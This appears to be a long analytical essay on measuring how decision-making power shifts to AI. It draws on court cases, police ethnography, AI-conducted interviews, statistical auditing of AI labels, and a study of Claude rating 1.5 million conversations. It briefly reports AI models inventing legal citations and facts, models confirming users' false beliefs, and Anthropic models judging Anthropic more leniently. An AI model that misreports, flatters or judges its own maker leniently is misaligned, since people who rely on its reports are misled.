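AI use can add to the evidence in court records. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) describes a New York ruling that a person's chats with an AI program were not privileged, so an opponent could demand them. Decisions made with a chatbot may therefore be easier to reconstruct than those made over the phone.

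### Who canceled the humanities grants

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars and organizations received letters canceling their grants, worth over $100 million in total, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency. The letters carried the signature of Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, so a list of government decisions compiled from official letters would have attributed the cancellations to him.

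Grantees sued that May. The government's official record of the decision included only 23 documents from the NEH, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In December, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete because it lacked, among other things, a shared spreadsheet that several agencies had used to review the grants. She ordered the government to produce the missing material and make officials available for questioning. The government produced about 3,700 documents in January 2026 but withheld another 96, which McMahon ordered it to hand over too.

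In March the plaintiffs, who include the American Council of Learned Societies, filed 39 exhibits, which the council lists on its website (ACLS, 2026). They show that Justin Fox of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, gave ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 grants. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and told it to answer yes or no with a brief reason. Fox testified that he hadn't defined DEI for the chatbot and didn't know how it interpreted the term, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. ChatGPT flagged a grant for an anthology of stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. McDonald testified that he didn't consider that grant DEI-related, but DOGE canceled it.

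The signature on the letters was also misleading. DOGE had placed it there, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. In one exhibit, the NEH's chief information officer told grantees that staff like himself "didn't realize it was happening."

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) ruled in May that DOGE officials had no legal authority to make the grant decisions. The government had argued that any discrimination in sorting the grants came from ChatGPT. She rejected this because, as SDNY Blog quotes her, DOGE "selected the AI tool, formulated the prompt," and set the criterion. One exhibit supports her reading. By ACLS's description, Fox marked as DEI all the grants that NEH staff had flagged as merely at risk of promoting it, so a person was setting the threshold.

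The lawsuit showed that a few officials from outside the NEH were in charge of the grant cuts and used AI to go faster. Someone who read only the letters would have blamed the NEH, and someone who knew only that ChatGPT was involved might have concluded that AI cut the grants. The government maintains that the cuts lawfully carried out the president's directives, and it appealed in July. The emails and testimony are already public, whatever the outcome of the appeal.

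Much of what the public saw depended on the plaintiffs, who posted about 25 hours of deposition video online. McMahon ordered them to take it down after the government reported harassment of the witnesses, including death threats. Ten days later, in *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) refused to extend the ban. She found that the public had no presumed right to see the videos, which weren't court documents because nobody had properly filed them, but that the government hadn't shown good cause to stop the plaintiffs from publishing them. The plaintiffs could also have chosen to keep the videos private.

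### What stays out of the record

A lawsuit over a more consequential use of software has made much less information public. In November 2023 two families sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict to cut off patients' care. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* reports that the program compares each patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient should need. The article also reports that, according to internal company documents, staff were supposed to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days and risked discipline if they didn't. If so, those employees kept their jobs and titles but lost most of their say over how long patients stayed, and labor statistics would not show that change.

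In March 2026, more than two years into the case, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the program works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgment. The court refused the plaintiffs' request for documents on employees' incentives to use the program, which might have shown how free they were to overrule it. Handing documents to an opponent doesn't make them public. The two sides filed some papers from this dispute over documents under temporary seal. Their *Joint Motion to Continue Sealing* (2026) lists the ones they agree should stay sealed. An opponent's lawyers are trying to win the case, and they may give up the public's access if that helps their client.

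Settlements keep even more out of court records. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused its leaders of abandoning the company's charitable purpose, went to trial in April 2026. The trial produced hundreds of exhibits and 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. The Ringer (2026) cites reports that Musk suggested a settlement two days before the trial and that an OpenAI founder rebuffed him. A settlement then would have prevented this testimony. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The public still got an unusually detailed look inside an AI company, because both sides could afford to go to trial and neither backed down.

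Most people who lose out to an automated decision do not appear in court records. Many American employment and consumer contracts require private arbitration, where hearings are closed and rulings usually go unpublished. Other people never contest the decision. In 2023, private plans under Medicare, the US health program for older people, denied 3.2 million requests to approve care. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and that more than 80% of the appealed denials were overturned.

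It's tempting to conclude that 80% of all denials were wrong. But patients probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the appeals don't show how many of the others were wrong. Suppose that every appeal reached the right answer, and take 80% as the success rate. Then at least

0.12 × 0.80 ≈ 10%

of all denials were wrong. If every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong, the figure would be about 98%. The appeals alone can't narrow this range. Most of them are decided inside the insurance system, too, so the cases that reach a court are a much smaller and probably stranger selection.

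Court records overrepresent harms to people who are organized, rich or well informed. The plaintiffs in the NEH case included national associations with thousands of members, and they had written notice of what they had lost. A patient, by contrast, may not know that software shortened her hospital stay. Court records also leave out shifts in power that break no law. If a company lawfully lets software make the decisions its managers used to make, nobody has grounds to sue, so no judge will order the company to explain who is in charge.

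### Invented cases in filings

Lawyers cite earlier rulings to support their arguments, and AI models sometimes invent such rulings. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. It had 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that blogs about legal AI. In March the total was 1,174.

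The database includes only cases that courts caught and wrote about. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, told the Los Angeles Times (*How a custody fight over an old dog*, 2026) that thousands of others may have escaped notice. There is also no count of the filings that lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly, so the total can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Anyone with a legal database can easily check whether a cited case exists. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, 53% of which were citations to nonexistent cases. Another 26% misdescribed real cases, and catching those requires reading the ruling.

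Opposing lawyers and judges are supposed to check the cases a lawyer cites, but this works only if they go back to the source. In a custody fight over a Labrador named Kyra, one lawyer cited two invented cases, and the opposing firm repeated them in its own filings, including a draft order that a judge then signed.

### Orders with invented facts

Invented precedents mostly mislead people about the law, but court records can also be wrong about events. In July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order temporarily blocking a state law against DEI programs in public schools and universities. The order listed parties who weren't in the case, quoted words that weren't in the law, and relied on declarations from four people who didn't exist or had never taken part. It also claimed that the law had already ended DEI programs at three colleges, though the programs were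 apparently fictitious. Anyone who used the order as evidence of how the law was affecting campuses would have been badly misled.

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors, and Wingate issued a new version, which still cited a case that doesn't exist. He removed the original from the case file and refused to restore it, according to PJ Media's *October's Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a hostile opinion piece that quotes the appeals court at length. The original survived because the state, the losing side, had kept a copy, and the appeals judges thanked it for supplying one. A public record should not depend on a litigant in this way.

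That October, Wingate wrote in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, and that the court had posted an early draft before anyone reviewed it. Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025) quotes him calling this "a lapse in human oversight." Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a year later the appeals court threw out his later injunction in the case and ordered that a different judge take over. A second federal judge, Julien Neals of New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit the same summer as Wingate's order. According to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* (2026), both judges admitted that staff had used AI and said the orders had skipped their usual review.

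These errors were caught partly because they were obvious to the lawyers, who knew who their clients were. If a draft got the names right but gave one side's evidence too little weight, the error would be much harder to spot. A person could still compare the ruling with the exhibits and declarations in the file.

### Transcripts and police reports

Many courts record hearings instead of employing a stenographer, and software can transcribe the recordings. Federal law requires the clerk to keep the original notes or recording for at least ten years, so people can check a transcript against the original. But they have to suspect a mistake first, and a missing "not" is easy to overlook because the sentence still reads smoothly.

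Recordings can also be harder to obtain than transcripts. The electronic filing system of the federal court in Manhattan doesn't accept audio or video, and a party needs the judge's permission to file a recording another way. In the NEH case, the public docket therefore held excerpts from the written transcripts, while the videos were on YouTube and the plaintiffs' websites. A future historian may be able to check a line of Fox's testimony against the video only if one of those copies survives.

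Axon, a large maker of police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that transcribes the camera's audio and uses a language model to draft a police report, which the officer edits and signs. Departments usually keep the recording for as long as their rules require, but Axon designed the program not to keep its first draft, so a defense lawyer may be unable to find out which words were the officer's. A California law passed in 2025 requires police to disclose that AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft.

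Even if every draft is preserved, a police report written from a camera's audio is a weaker check than one written from memory. An officer's memory and a camera make different errors, but a report based on the audio will agree with the recording even when the audio is misleading, for example when a bystander shouts that a man has a gun and the man is holding a phone. The older reports were hardly independent either, since officers' memories can be self-serving and some officers watched the video before writing. Most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, so often nobody compares the report with the recording.

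### Rules on AI, and whether people follow them

Courts have mostly responded to generative AI with rules about checking its output. In 2025 California required state courts that let staff use generative AI to adopt a policy by mid-December, with steps for verifying the output. The federal judiciary sent its courts interim guidance that summer. It also published for comment a proposed rule of evidence that would hold AI output offered without an expert witness to the reliability standard for expert testimony. Many judges have their own orders, some of which require lawyers to disclose AI use or certify that a person checked the citations.

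There's little evidence on how well people comply with courts' AI rules. Legal Reader reports 574 US cases involving AI errors in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. That rise could reflect more AI use or more watchful judges rather than worse compliance. About 60% of the cases involved people representing themselves, many of whom may never have seen the rules. Penalties for similar errors vary widely.

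A certificate also depends on what the lawyer thinks checking means. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a clerk warned a lawyer that his draft contained fabricated quotes. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven false or distorted quotes, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

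Under Wingate's new procedure, a second clerk must review every draft, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. An invented case can't be printed from Westlaw, so the rule should catch that error even if the reviewer misses it. But drafts stay inside a judge's chambers, so nobody outside can see whether the staff follow the procedure.

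## Ethnography

The signature on the NEH's letters was misleading, but the public learned that only because grantees sued. An ethnographer can sometimes find out who makes decisions without a lawsuit, by watching them being made. Ethnographers spend months or years among the people they study, sitting in on meetings, following people through the working day, and writing down what they do as well as what they say. They also use interviews and documents to learn about things they can't watch, such as how a job has changed over ten years.

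Ethnographers revise their categories during fieldwork, whereas pollsters have to settle their questions before the first interview. For example, an ethnographer who comes to study managers and notices that a receptionist controls access to them can start following the receptionist.

This flexibility matters because most records of power describe formal authority. For example, some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. One register describes Avola, a tool for assessing benefit claims, as mere support for caseworkers, who make the final decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance," since caseworkers may take the tool's output as objective or feel pressure from managers to accept it. That argument relies on the register and earlier research, so it shows only what could go wrong. Somebody would have to watch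 caseworkers at work to learn whether they ever overrule Avola.

### Who chose the hotspots

Dutch police began using a program called the Criminal Anticipation System (CAS) in 2013 to predict where and when crimes would happen. CAS used 50 variables, such as family income and recent crimes nearby, to score areas of 125 by 125 meters for each four-hour block, and displayed the results as a heat map. Managers hoped officers would rely on data instead of gut feeling.

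*Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) describes the police in one large city, who gave the researchers access in October 2016. Over the first 23 months, Waardenburg spent 410 hours observing, including at 90 briefings and 22 team meetings. The researchers also held 18 formal interviews with data scientists, managers and officers.

The program's developer thought patrol officers would ignore raw predictions because they were "very eager to act and not very eager to think." The police therefore gave the job of explaining the output to some back-office staff who had looked up records for investigators, and retitled them intelligence officers. Their office had low status and was known informally as a shelter for officers with back problems or illnesses.

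The output was hard to explain. The heat map regularly covered whole districts in hotspots, and CAS predicted car burglaries in places where cars weren't allowed. The intelligence officers couldn't see which variables mattered most, so they used their own judgment. On one shift, CAS produced two hotspots that came up all the time and two that otherwise never did. Two intelligence officers chose the new ones because they thought patrol officers would find the old ones boring. They also added suspects from other police databases to the briefing slides, where the names looked like part of the prediction. When patrol officers objected that one suspect was too serious a criminal to watch for nuisance, their commander replied that the name came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link, and the officers dropped the matter.

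Waardenburg and her co-authors concluded that the intelligence officers' judgments were driving patrols in practice. *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022), a later paper based on 31 months at the same site, reports that the intelligence officers eventually substituted their own judgment for the predictions, while patrol officers credited the algorithm. One patrol officer assumed that a machine with so many variables must be a "monster." Another trusted the data over the neighborhood officer, who he thought had his own agenda.

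If a pollster had asked these patrol officers whether an algorithm guided their work, most would probably have said yes. The survey would have shown power moving from people to software, when much of it had moved from neighborhood officers to intelligence officers in a back office. A pollster could have asked about the intelligence officers too, but would have needed the fieldwork to know that they mattered.

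The case is therefore a reason not to treat every report of AI control as a loss of human control. But patrol officers still lost influence, and they stopped arguing with decisions they believed came from a machine. If the police later bought a program that actually chose the hotspots, its users would already be in the habit of obeying it. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) describes a similar pattern in city governments, where AI reorganizes frontline workers' discretion more than it removes it and can shift that discretion to places that are harder to see.

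### What workers and managers hide

CAS was a simple statistical model, and there is less fieldwork on newer tools. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Terry, 2026) reports on a large technology company where several teams shared an AI agent that could act without being asked. The agent disrupted unwritten rules for working together, and people had to renegotiate how much to trust it and how much control to keep.

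Some workers hide their use of AI, which makes it hard to study even from inside an office. Participants in *Configuration Work* (2025) described a climate of self-censorship in which workers underreport their use, especially when they expect others to find it problematic. The researchers therefore met participants away from work, in a "studio" where they could reproduce their tasks with the tools and talk freely. The process typically takes six to eight months.

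Managers can have the opposite incentive. Tech Policy Press' *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* describes interviews with 50 middle managers over eight months. They were expected to pretend that their company's AI rollout was very successful, and the job market made it risky to refuse. In the same company, staff could be hiding AI use from managers who are exaggerating it to executives. The Census Bureau's figure for the share of firms using AI could therefore be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

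### Access, speed and the observer

Ethnographers usually need permission from the organization they study, and the organizations with the most to hide can refuse it. The Dutch police didn't at first let Waardenburg join patrols full time, so she started in the intelligence department, which turned out to be where power was growing.

Permission to observe people can also come with a role that makes them wary. Rheams (2024) studied support engineers at the software company Atlassian to help design an AI assistant for them. Rheams reports that the research was harder because Rheams was an Atlassian employee advising senior leadership and because people at the time saw AI as a threat to customer service jobs. The engineers had good reason not to show a researcher which parts of their job were easy to automate.

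Fieldwork is also slow and covers few places. The journal article on the Dutch police came out more than five years after the fieldwork began. Nearly all of the country's 168 police stations used CAS, but the researchers studied only one city, and another might have been different. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouse workers, found that what an algorithmic tool does in practice always depends on the situation, regardless of how its designers meant it to work.

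The observer's bias is another problem. Waardenburg did all the observing, so nobody had a second set of notes to compare with hers. Ethnographers usually keep their notes private to protect the people in them, so readers have to trust their choice of scenes. Someone who spends two years with a group may come to see things its way, and people may behave differently when she is watching. These faults are serious, but a language model is unlikely to share them, so they needn't weaken fieldwork as a check on AI-produced accounts unless the ethnographer has a chatbot analyze her notes.

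### The dispute over AI analysis

A long study can leave a researcher with thousands of pages of notes and transcripts. She codes them by attaching labels to passages, then groups the labels into themes. A language model can produce both the labels and the themes in minutes.

*We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (2025) is an open letter by 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries. Reflexive research treats the researcher's own position and reactions as part of the analysis, while other methods treat them as a source of error. The signatories argue that only a person can do this kind of research, because only a person has a position to reflect on. Glessmer's approving summary, *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)* (2026), lists two more of their reasons: that generative AI cannot make meaning, and that it harms the environment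 and the workers who filter out toxic content.

Critics of the letter mostly object to its scope. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), themselves qualitative researchers, argue in *Beyond Binary Positions* that total rejection misunderstands how people already use the tools and could isolate the field. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer point out in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?* that generative AI isn't one method, since researchers can run and configure many open models themselves. Goh (2026) argues in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* that the claim that AI can't make meaning contradicts what researchers find when they use it carefully. He adds that qualitative research helps institutions decide whose experiences count, so refusing the tools also affects who gets heard.

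Whether a model can make meaning may not matter much for detecting shifts in power. A model could understand every transcript and still pass over the same kinds of passage in every study. If hundreds of researchers relied on the same few models, their studies would start to contain the same errors instead of independent ones. This is a reason for people to keep doing much of the analysis, even if the signatories are wrong about meaning. It doesn't justify a ban, because some projects could use AI as long as enough others didn't.

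Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, also rejects the all-or-nothing framing and asks who has authority over the interpretation. A researcher who has a model find every mention of a supervisor keeps more authority than one who asks it for the themes. She may still miss whatever the search missed. But if she did the fieldwork herself, she may notice that the results leave out an argument she remembers. Someone who had only the transcripts would have no memory of the fieldwork to check the results against.

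Testing AI coding against human coding ought to settle some of this. Tanisha Jowsey, the letter's lead author and one of its organizers, also worked on *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025), which set out to determine how accurately and efficiently generative AI finds themes. But an accuracy test needs a right answer. BLS has one for most workplace injuries, because trained staff can agree on whether a nurse strained her back, and its software apparently does better than they do. Themes have no single right answer, since two good researchers can find different ones in the same interviews.

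People disagree even about simple ratings. In work for *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), two people rated how specific some 400 interview answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the same score 53% of the time and came within one point 94% of the time. A model that matched one of them exactly 53% of the time would do as well as the second person. High agreement can also be uninformative. The same two people agreed 93% of the time on whether answers were on topic, but nearly all the answers were, so a rater who gave every answer a 5 without reading it would have done about as well.

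### Interviews conducted by AI

Those answers came from an experiment on whether AI can also conduct interviews. Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed chat with either a trained human interviewer or a small language model running on the researchers' own server. Both interviewers used the same guide, with questions about times when the students had needed help with their studies.

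| Average per interview | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters of text from the student | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Seconds to write the next question | 3 | 39 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The AI interviewer collected about 65% more text in roughly the same time, partly because the researchers let it ask up to 44 questions, a limit it reached in seven of its 20 interviews. The differences in specificity and answer length were not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points in specificity. Five students skipped a total of 22 questions, all with the AI, perhaps because they found it easier to refuse a machine or grew tired of being probed. The researchers excluded the first day's four AI interviews because the system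 had repeated questions and once produced long passages of irrelevant text.

The model was small and not trained to interview, so a larger one with that training would probably do better. The comparison also disadvantaged the human interviewers, who had some training but weren't experts and couldn't use their voices or build rapport. Guven and colleagues say their results don't show that AI can replace expert interviewers.

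The main gain from AI interviewers is scale. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes participants opening a link and talking to an AI interviewer whenever it suits them, though the paper treats equivalence to human interviews as untested. Researchers could put open questions to thousands of people this way, and unlike in simulated surveys, real people would supply the answers. But a frightened clerk may need to trust someone before she talks, and an interviewer that only follows up on a fixed list of questions, as this one did, can't redirect the study. If one model conducts every interview, they also share its biases, which averaging doesn't remove. Guven and colleagues seated the students on site, partly to stop them from using chatbots to answer, which online participants could do.

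### How fieldwork and statistics check each other

By the end of 2017, more than 90 Dutch police stations used CAS, and a table of adoption would have counted them all alike. The fieldwork suggests it would be better to count how often intelligence officers dropped a predicted hotspot or added a suspect. If the police kept the predictions and the briefing slides, a statistician could compare them at every station to get this count. That would show whether the city Waardenburg studied was typical, which more time in the same city could not.

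Fieldwork can also uncover faults in recorded data. When Waardenburg later spent about a year with emergency response officers, she found that they sometimes avoided work because of the data entry it would create. A fall in recorded crime, the kind of data CAS was trained on, might therefore partly reflect officers avoiding paperwork.

Researchers can also plan ethnography and an experiment together. For *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher rode with American officers during a randomized experiment that sent marked or unmarked cars to areas where software predicted crime. If crime hadn't fallen there, the crime figures alone couldn't have shown whether the predictions were poor or the officers had ignored them, but a researcher in the car might have been able to tell.

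Statistics are an especially useful check on interviews when the interviewer has a stake in the answer. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, which Anthropic sells. The people interviewed described few layoffs but reduced hiring. The sample excludes companies that gave up Claude, and managers may not want to tell a supplier about layoffs. But the ADP payroll records also show less hiring, at least of young workers in occupations exposed to AI, and managers' wish to make a good impression can't have affected those records. The interviews add the reasons managers give for hiring less, though some managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

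## Checking an AI-produced account against a human-coded sample

If an AI model has classified a million documents, people can check its work by classifying a random subset themselves, without seeing the AI's answers, and comparing the results. This human-coded sample takes much less work than running a separate channel, and it can show how far off the AI is on average and in which direction.

### How many cases people have to read

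Suppose an AI model marks the company documents in which software, rather than a person, made a decision. An auditor scores each document in the sample 1 if only the human coder marked it, −1 if only the AI did, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the AI's net undercount as a share of the sampled documents. A negative average means the AI overcounted.

Let s be the standard deviation of the scores and n the number of documents in the sample. The average then has a standard error of s/√n. Auditors usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, so they call the average a real error only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also usually want an 80% chance of noticing an error of size d (the audit's power), which means that d has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. So d = 2.8 × s/√n, and therefore

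n = 7.84 × s²/d²

If people and the AI disagree about 9% of the documents, the standard deviation of their differences, s, is about 0.3. Auditors then need 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004 = 1,764 documents to detect an average error of two percentage points.

This formula doesn't include N, the number of documents the AI classified. N matters a little when the sample is a large share of those documents, and auditors can then divide n by 1 + n/N.

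| Documents the AI classified | Documents people must read |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 1,733 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,761 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,764 |

Going from a million documents to a hundred million therefore adds three documents to the audit. This is the best argument that human checking can keep up with automated analysis. However, detecting an error of one point instead of two takes four times as many documents, or 7,056. Each figure also needs its own sample, so detecting a two-point error in each of the 50 US states separately takes about 50 samples, or roughly 88,000 documents.

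Researchers often read far fewer texts than this. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers from leading social science journals and found 27 that used language models to measure a social concept, in 50 separate tasks. The papers reported no validation for eight of the tasks. One validation sample had 50 posts out of 68,000. By the formula above, with s at 0.3, an audit of 50 posts would reliably detect an average error only if it were about 12 points or more. The audit would have been nearly as weak if the researchers had collected only 5,000 posts, because its sensitivity depends mainly on the number of posts audited.

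An earlier review, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), covered 93 papers on using language models to label data. Only four of them raised the concern that labeling errors could distort researchers' statistical conclusions.

### Correcting the figure

Once people have measured the AI's average error, they can subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out how to do this and still calculate an honest margin of error. For an average or a share, the estimate is

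corrected figure = (AI's average over all cases) + (average of human answer minus AI answer in the sample)

Suppose the AI found software making the decision in 12% of a million documents. People then read a random sample of 1,000. They answer yes for 47 documents where the AI answered no, and no for 17 where the AI answered yes. The average difference is (47 − 17)/1,000, or three percentage points, so the corrected figure is 15%.

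The margin of error has two parts, one for the sample and one for the full collection:

margin = 1.96 × √(s²/n + v/N)

Here v is the variance of the AI's answers, 0.12 × 0.88 ≈ 0.106, and s² is 64/1,000 − 0.03² ≈ 0.063. The first term is 0.000063 and the second is 0.0000001, so the million documents add almost nothing to the uncertainty. The margin is about 1.6 points. Without the AI, the 1,000 human answers would have given 15% with a margin of 2.2 points, and people would have had to read about 2,000 documents, twice as many, to get it down to 1.6.

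Using the AI's classifications without correction would have given an estimate of 12% with a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points. That estimate looks far more precise than the corrected one, but the two differ by nearly fifty times that margin. Classifying another million documents would have narrowed the margin further without correcting the error.

An inaccurate AI can make the combined estimate less precise than the human sample alone. In this example, that happens if people and the AI disagree about more than roughly 13% of the documents. *PPI++* (2023), a later version of the method, avoids this problem by adjusting to the quality of the AI's answers.

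Angelopoulos and colleagues assume nothing about how the AI works, but their correction requires that the sample come from the same population as the rest of the documents and that the AI's answers not depend on the sample. If researchers keep rewording the prompt until the AI agrees with their 1,000 human answers, and then use the same answers for the correction, the correction will be too small. Adjusting prompts this way is fairly common. Desai and colleagues found eight papers in which researchers had refined their prompts by informal trial and error, so it's worth keeping a fresh sample for the audit. Documents that the AI declined to classify also have to stay in the data. In one paper Desai and colleagues reviewed, the researchers dropped posts that had triggered the model's content filter, and such posts may well differ from the rest.

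Random selection makes the check valid even when several AI models share an error. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method that lets auditors look at results as they go and stop when they have enough evidence. In one test, the correlation between the AI judges' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82. In another, every judge failed on the same cases, about 8% of the total. The method remained valid in both because a random human audit is as likely to find a shared mistake as an individual one. The only effect of worse judges was that people had to label more cases.

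The correction applies to the average, which can hide large differences between categories. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined a system that picks out social facts, such as unstable housing, from doctors' notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. An overall correction would have been of little use to someone interested only in one of the categories with the lowest agreement.

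### Claude's ratings of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors, is probably the most direct attempt so far to measure disempowerment with AI. Two of the four, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The other two worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, at the time of the study. The study covers 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

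The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment potential, since a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. It has three forms. The first, reality distortion potential, means the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. The other two concern users who hand over to the AI their moral judgments, or decisions that depend on their values. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on the three forms and on four related conditions, such as the user's vulnerability.

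Severe reality distortion potential, such as confirming a user's belief that the government is stalking them, appeared in about 1,140 of the sampled conversations, or 0.076% (about one in 1,300). Sampling error is about 0.004 percentage points either way, so nearly all the doubt is about whether Claude's ratings were right. Claude was judging its own conduct or that of another Anthropic model, as in the circularity argument. Finke and Casper found that Anthropic's models go easier on Anthropic than on other companies, which is a reason to check the ratings but doesn't show that these were lenient.

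Anthropic's summary of the study mentions that the researchers validated the ratings against human labels, and the paper reports that over 95% fell within one level of the human rating. Readers could easily mistake this for 95% exact agreement between Claude and a person, which is a stricter test. A rater that answered "mild" every time, without reading anything, would be within one level of none, mild and moderate, and would miss only severe cases. On a random sample of ordinary conversations, it would score above 99.9% on this measure for reality distortion.

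In the test described in the paper's Appendix B, the researchers sampled English conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, deliberately including more that an early version of the classifier had marked as severe. One person rated 50 of them on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 matched the person's rating exactly in 260 cases (74.29%) and came within one level in 337 (96.29%). It was off by two or more levels in the remaining 13.

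The test includes extra severe cases, so a rater that labeled everything mild would do worse on it than on ordinary conversations. How much worse depends on how many of the 350 human ratings were severe, which the appendix doesn't report. If 20% were severe, that rater would score 80%, and Claude's 96% would be a real achievement. If 5% were, it would score 95%, almost the same as Claude.

A more serious problem is that a test with a one-level tolerance counts "moderate" as correct for a severe case, while the 0.076% figure depends entirely on where Claude draws the line between those two levels. Exact agreement is a more useful measure, and 74% is not obviously bad for such a subtle judgment. The two people who rated interview answers on a five-point scale for Guven and colleagues gave the same score only 53% of the time. But the study of Claude had only one human rater, so we don't know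 how often people would agree about these conversations. Each scale also had 50 ratings, so 74% accuracy on any one scale has a margin of error of about 12 points. According to the paper, Claude found action distortion, where users hand over decisions, harder to rate than some of the other scales.

The validation also can't provide the kind of correction that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, because its 50 conversations were not a random sample of the 1.5 million. People who click a thumbs up or down differ from people who don't, and the researchers say this feedback may over-represent problematic conversations. Protecting users' privacy was a good reason to use it. No human read the raw text of the conversations in the main study, and the paper states that nobody viewed user data without permission. The main dataset therefore has no human-coded sample.

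No human checked the screening step either. The researchers compared Haiku's decisions with Opus's ratings on 5,000 feedback conversations and found that Haiku had screened out about 12% of those Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Conversations that both models missed would not show up in this comparison.

The researchers found one of Claude's mistakes without a human sample, by having a model group the flagged conversations by type. Among conversations flagged because the user treated Claude as an authority, the second most common type was the reverse, with users making Claude call them "Master." The classifier had flagged talk of masters and servants without distinguishing which role the user had.

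The study presents its results as a broad picture and not as precise rates, which seems right. The comparisons between subjects are more reliable than the rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three forms, against under 1% of those on software development. Classification errors could produce a gap that large only if Claude made them much more often in one subject than in the other. That is possible, since people rarely talk about their feelings while fixing code, but 50 conversations are too few to test it.

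Moderate and severe cases became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but this rise needs more checking. A constant bias in the classifier would not have created the trend, but one that grew as users' conversations changed might have. The researchers had feedback conversations that people could read, so they could have tested for this with a small human-coded sample from each month.

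### Rare events

A random sample works well for a trait found in 12% of documents but nearly fails for one found in 0.076%. A sample of 1,000 random conversations would contain 0.76 severe cases on average, and 47% of such samples would contain none. Estimating the rate to within a quarter of its value would take about 3.84 / (0.25² × 0.00076), or roughly 81,000 conversations, regardless of the total number of conversations.

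Rarity also magnifies false alarms. Let θ be the true rate, r the share of true cases that the AI catches, and f the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

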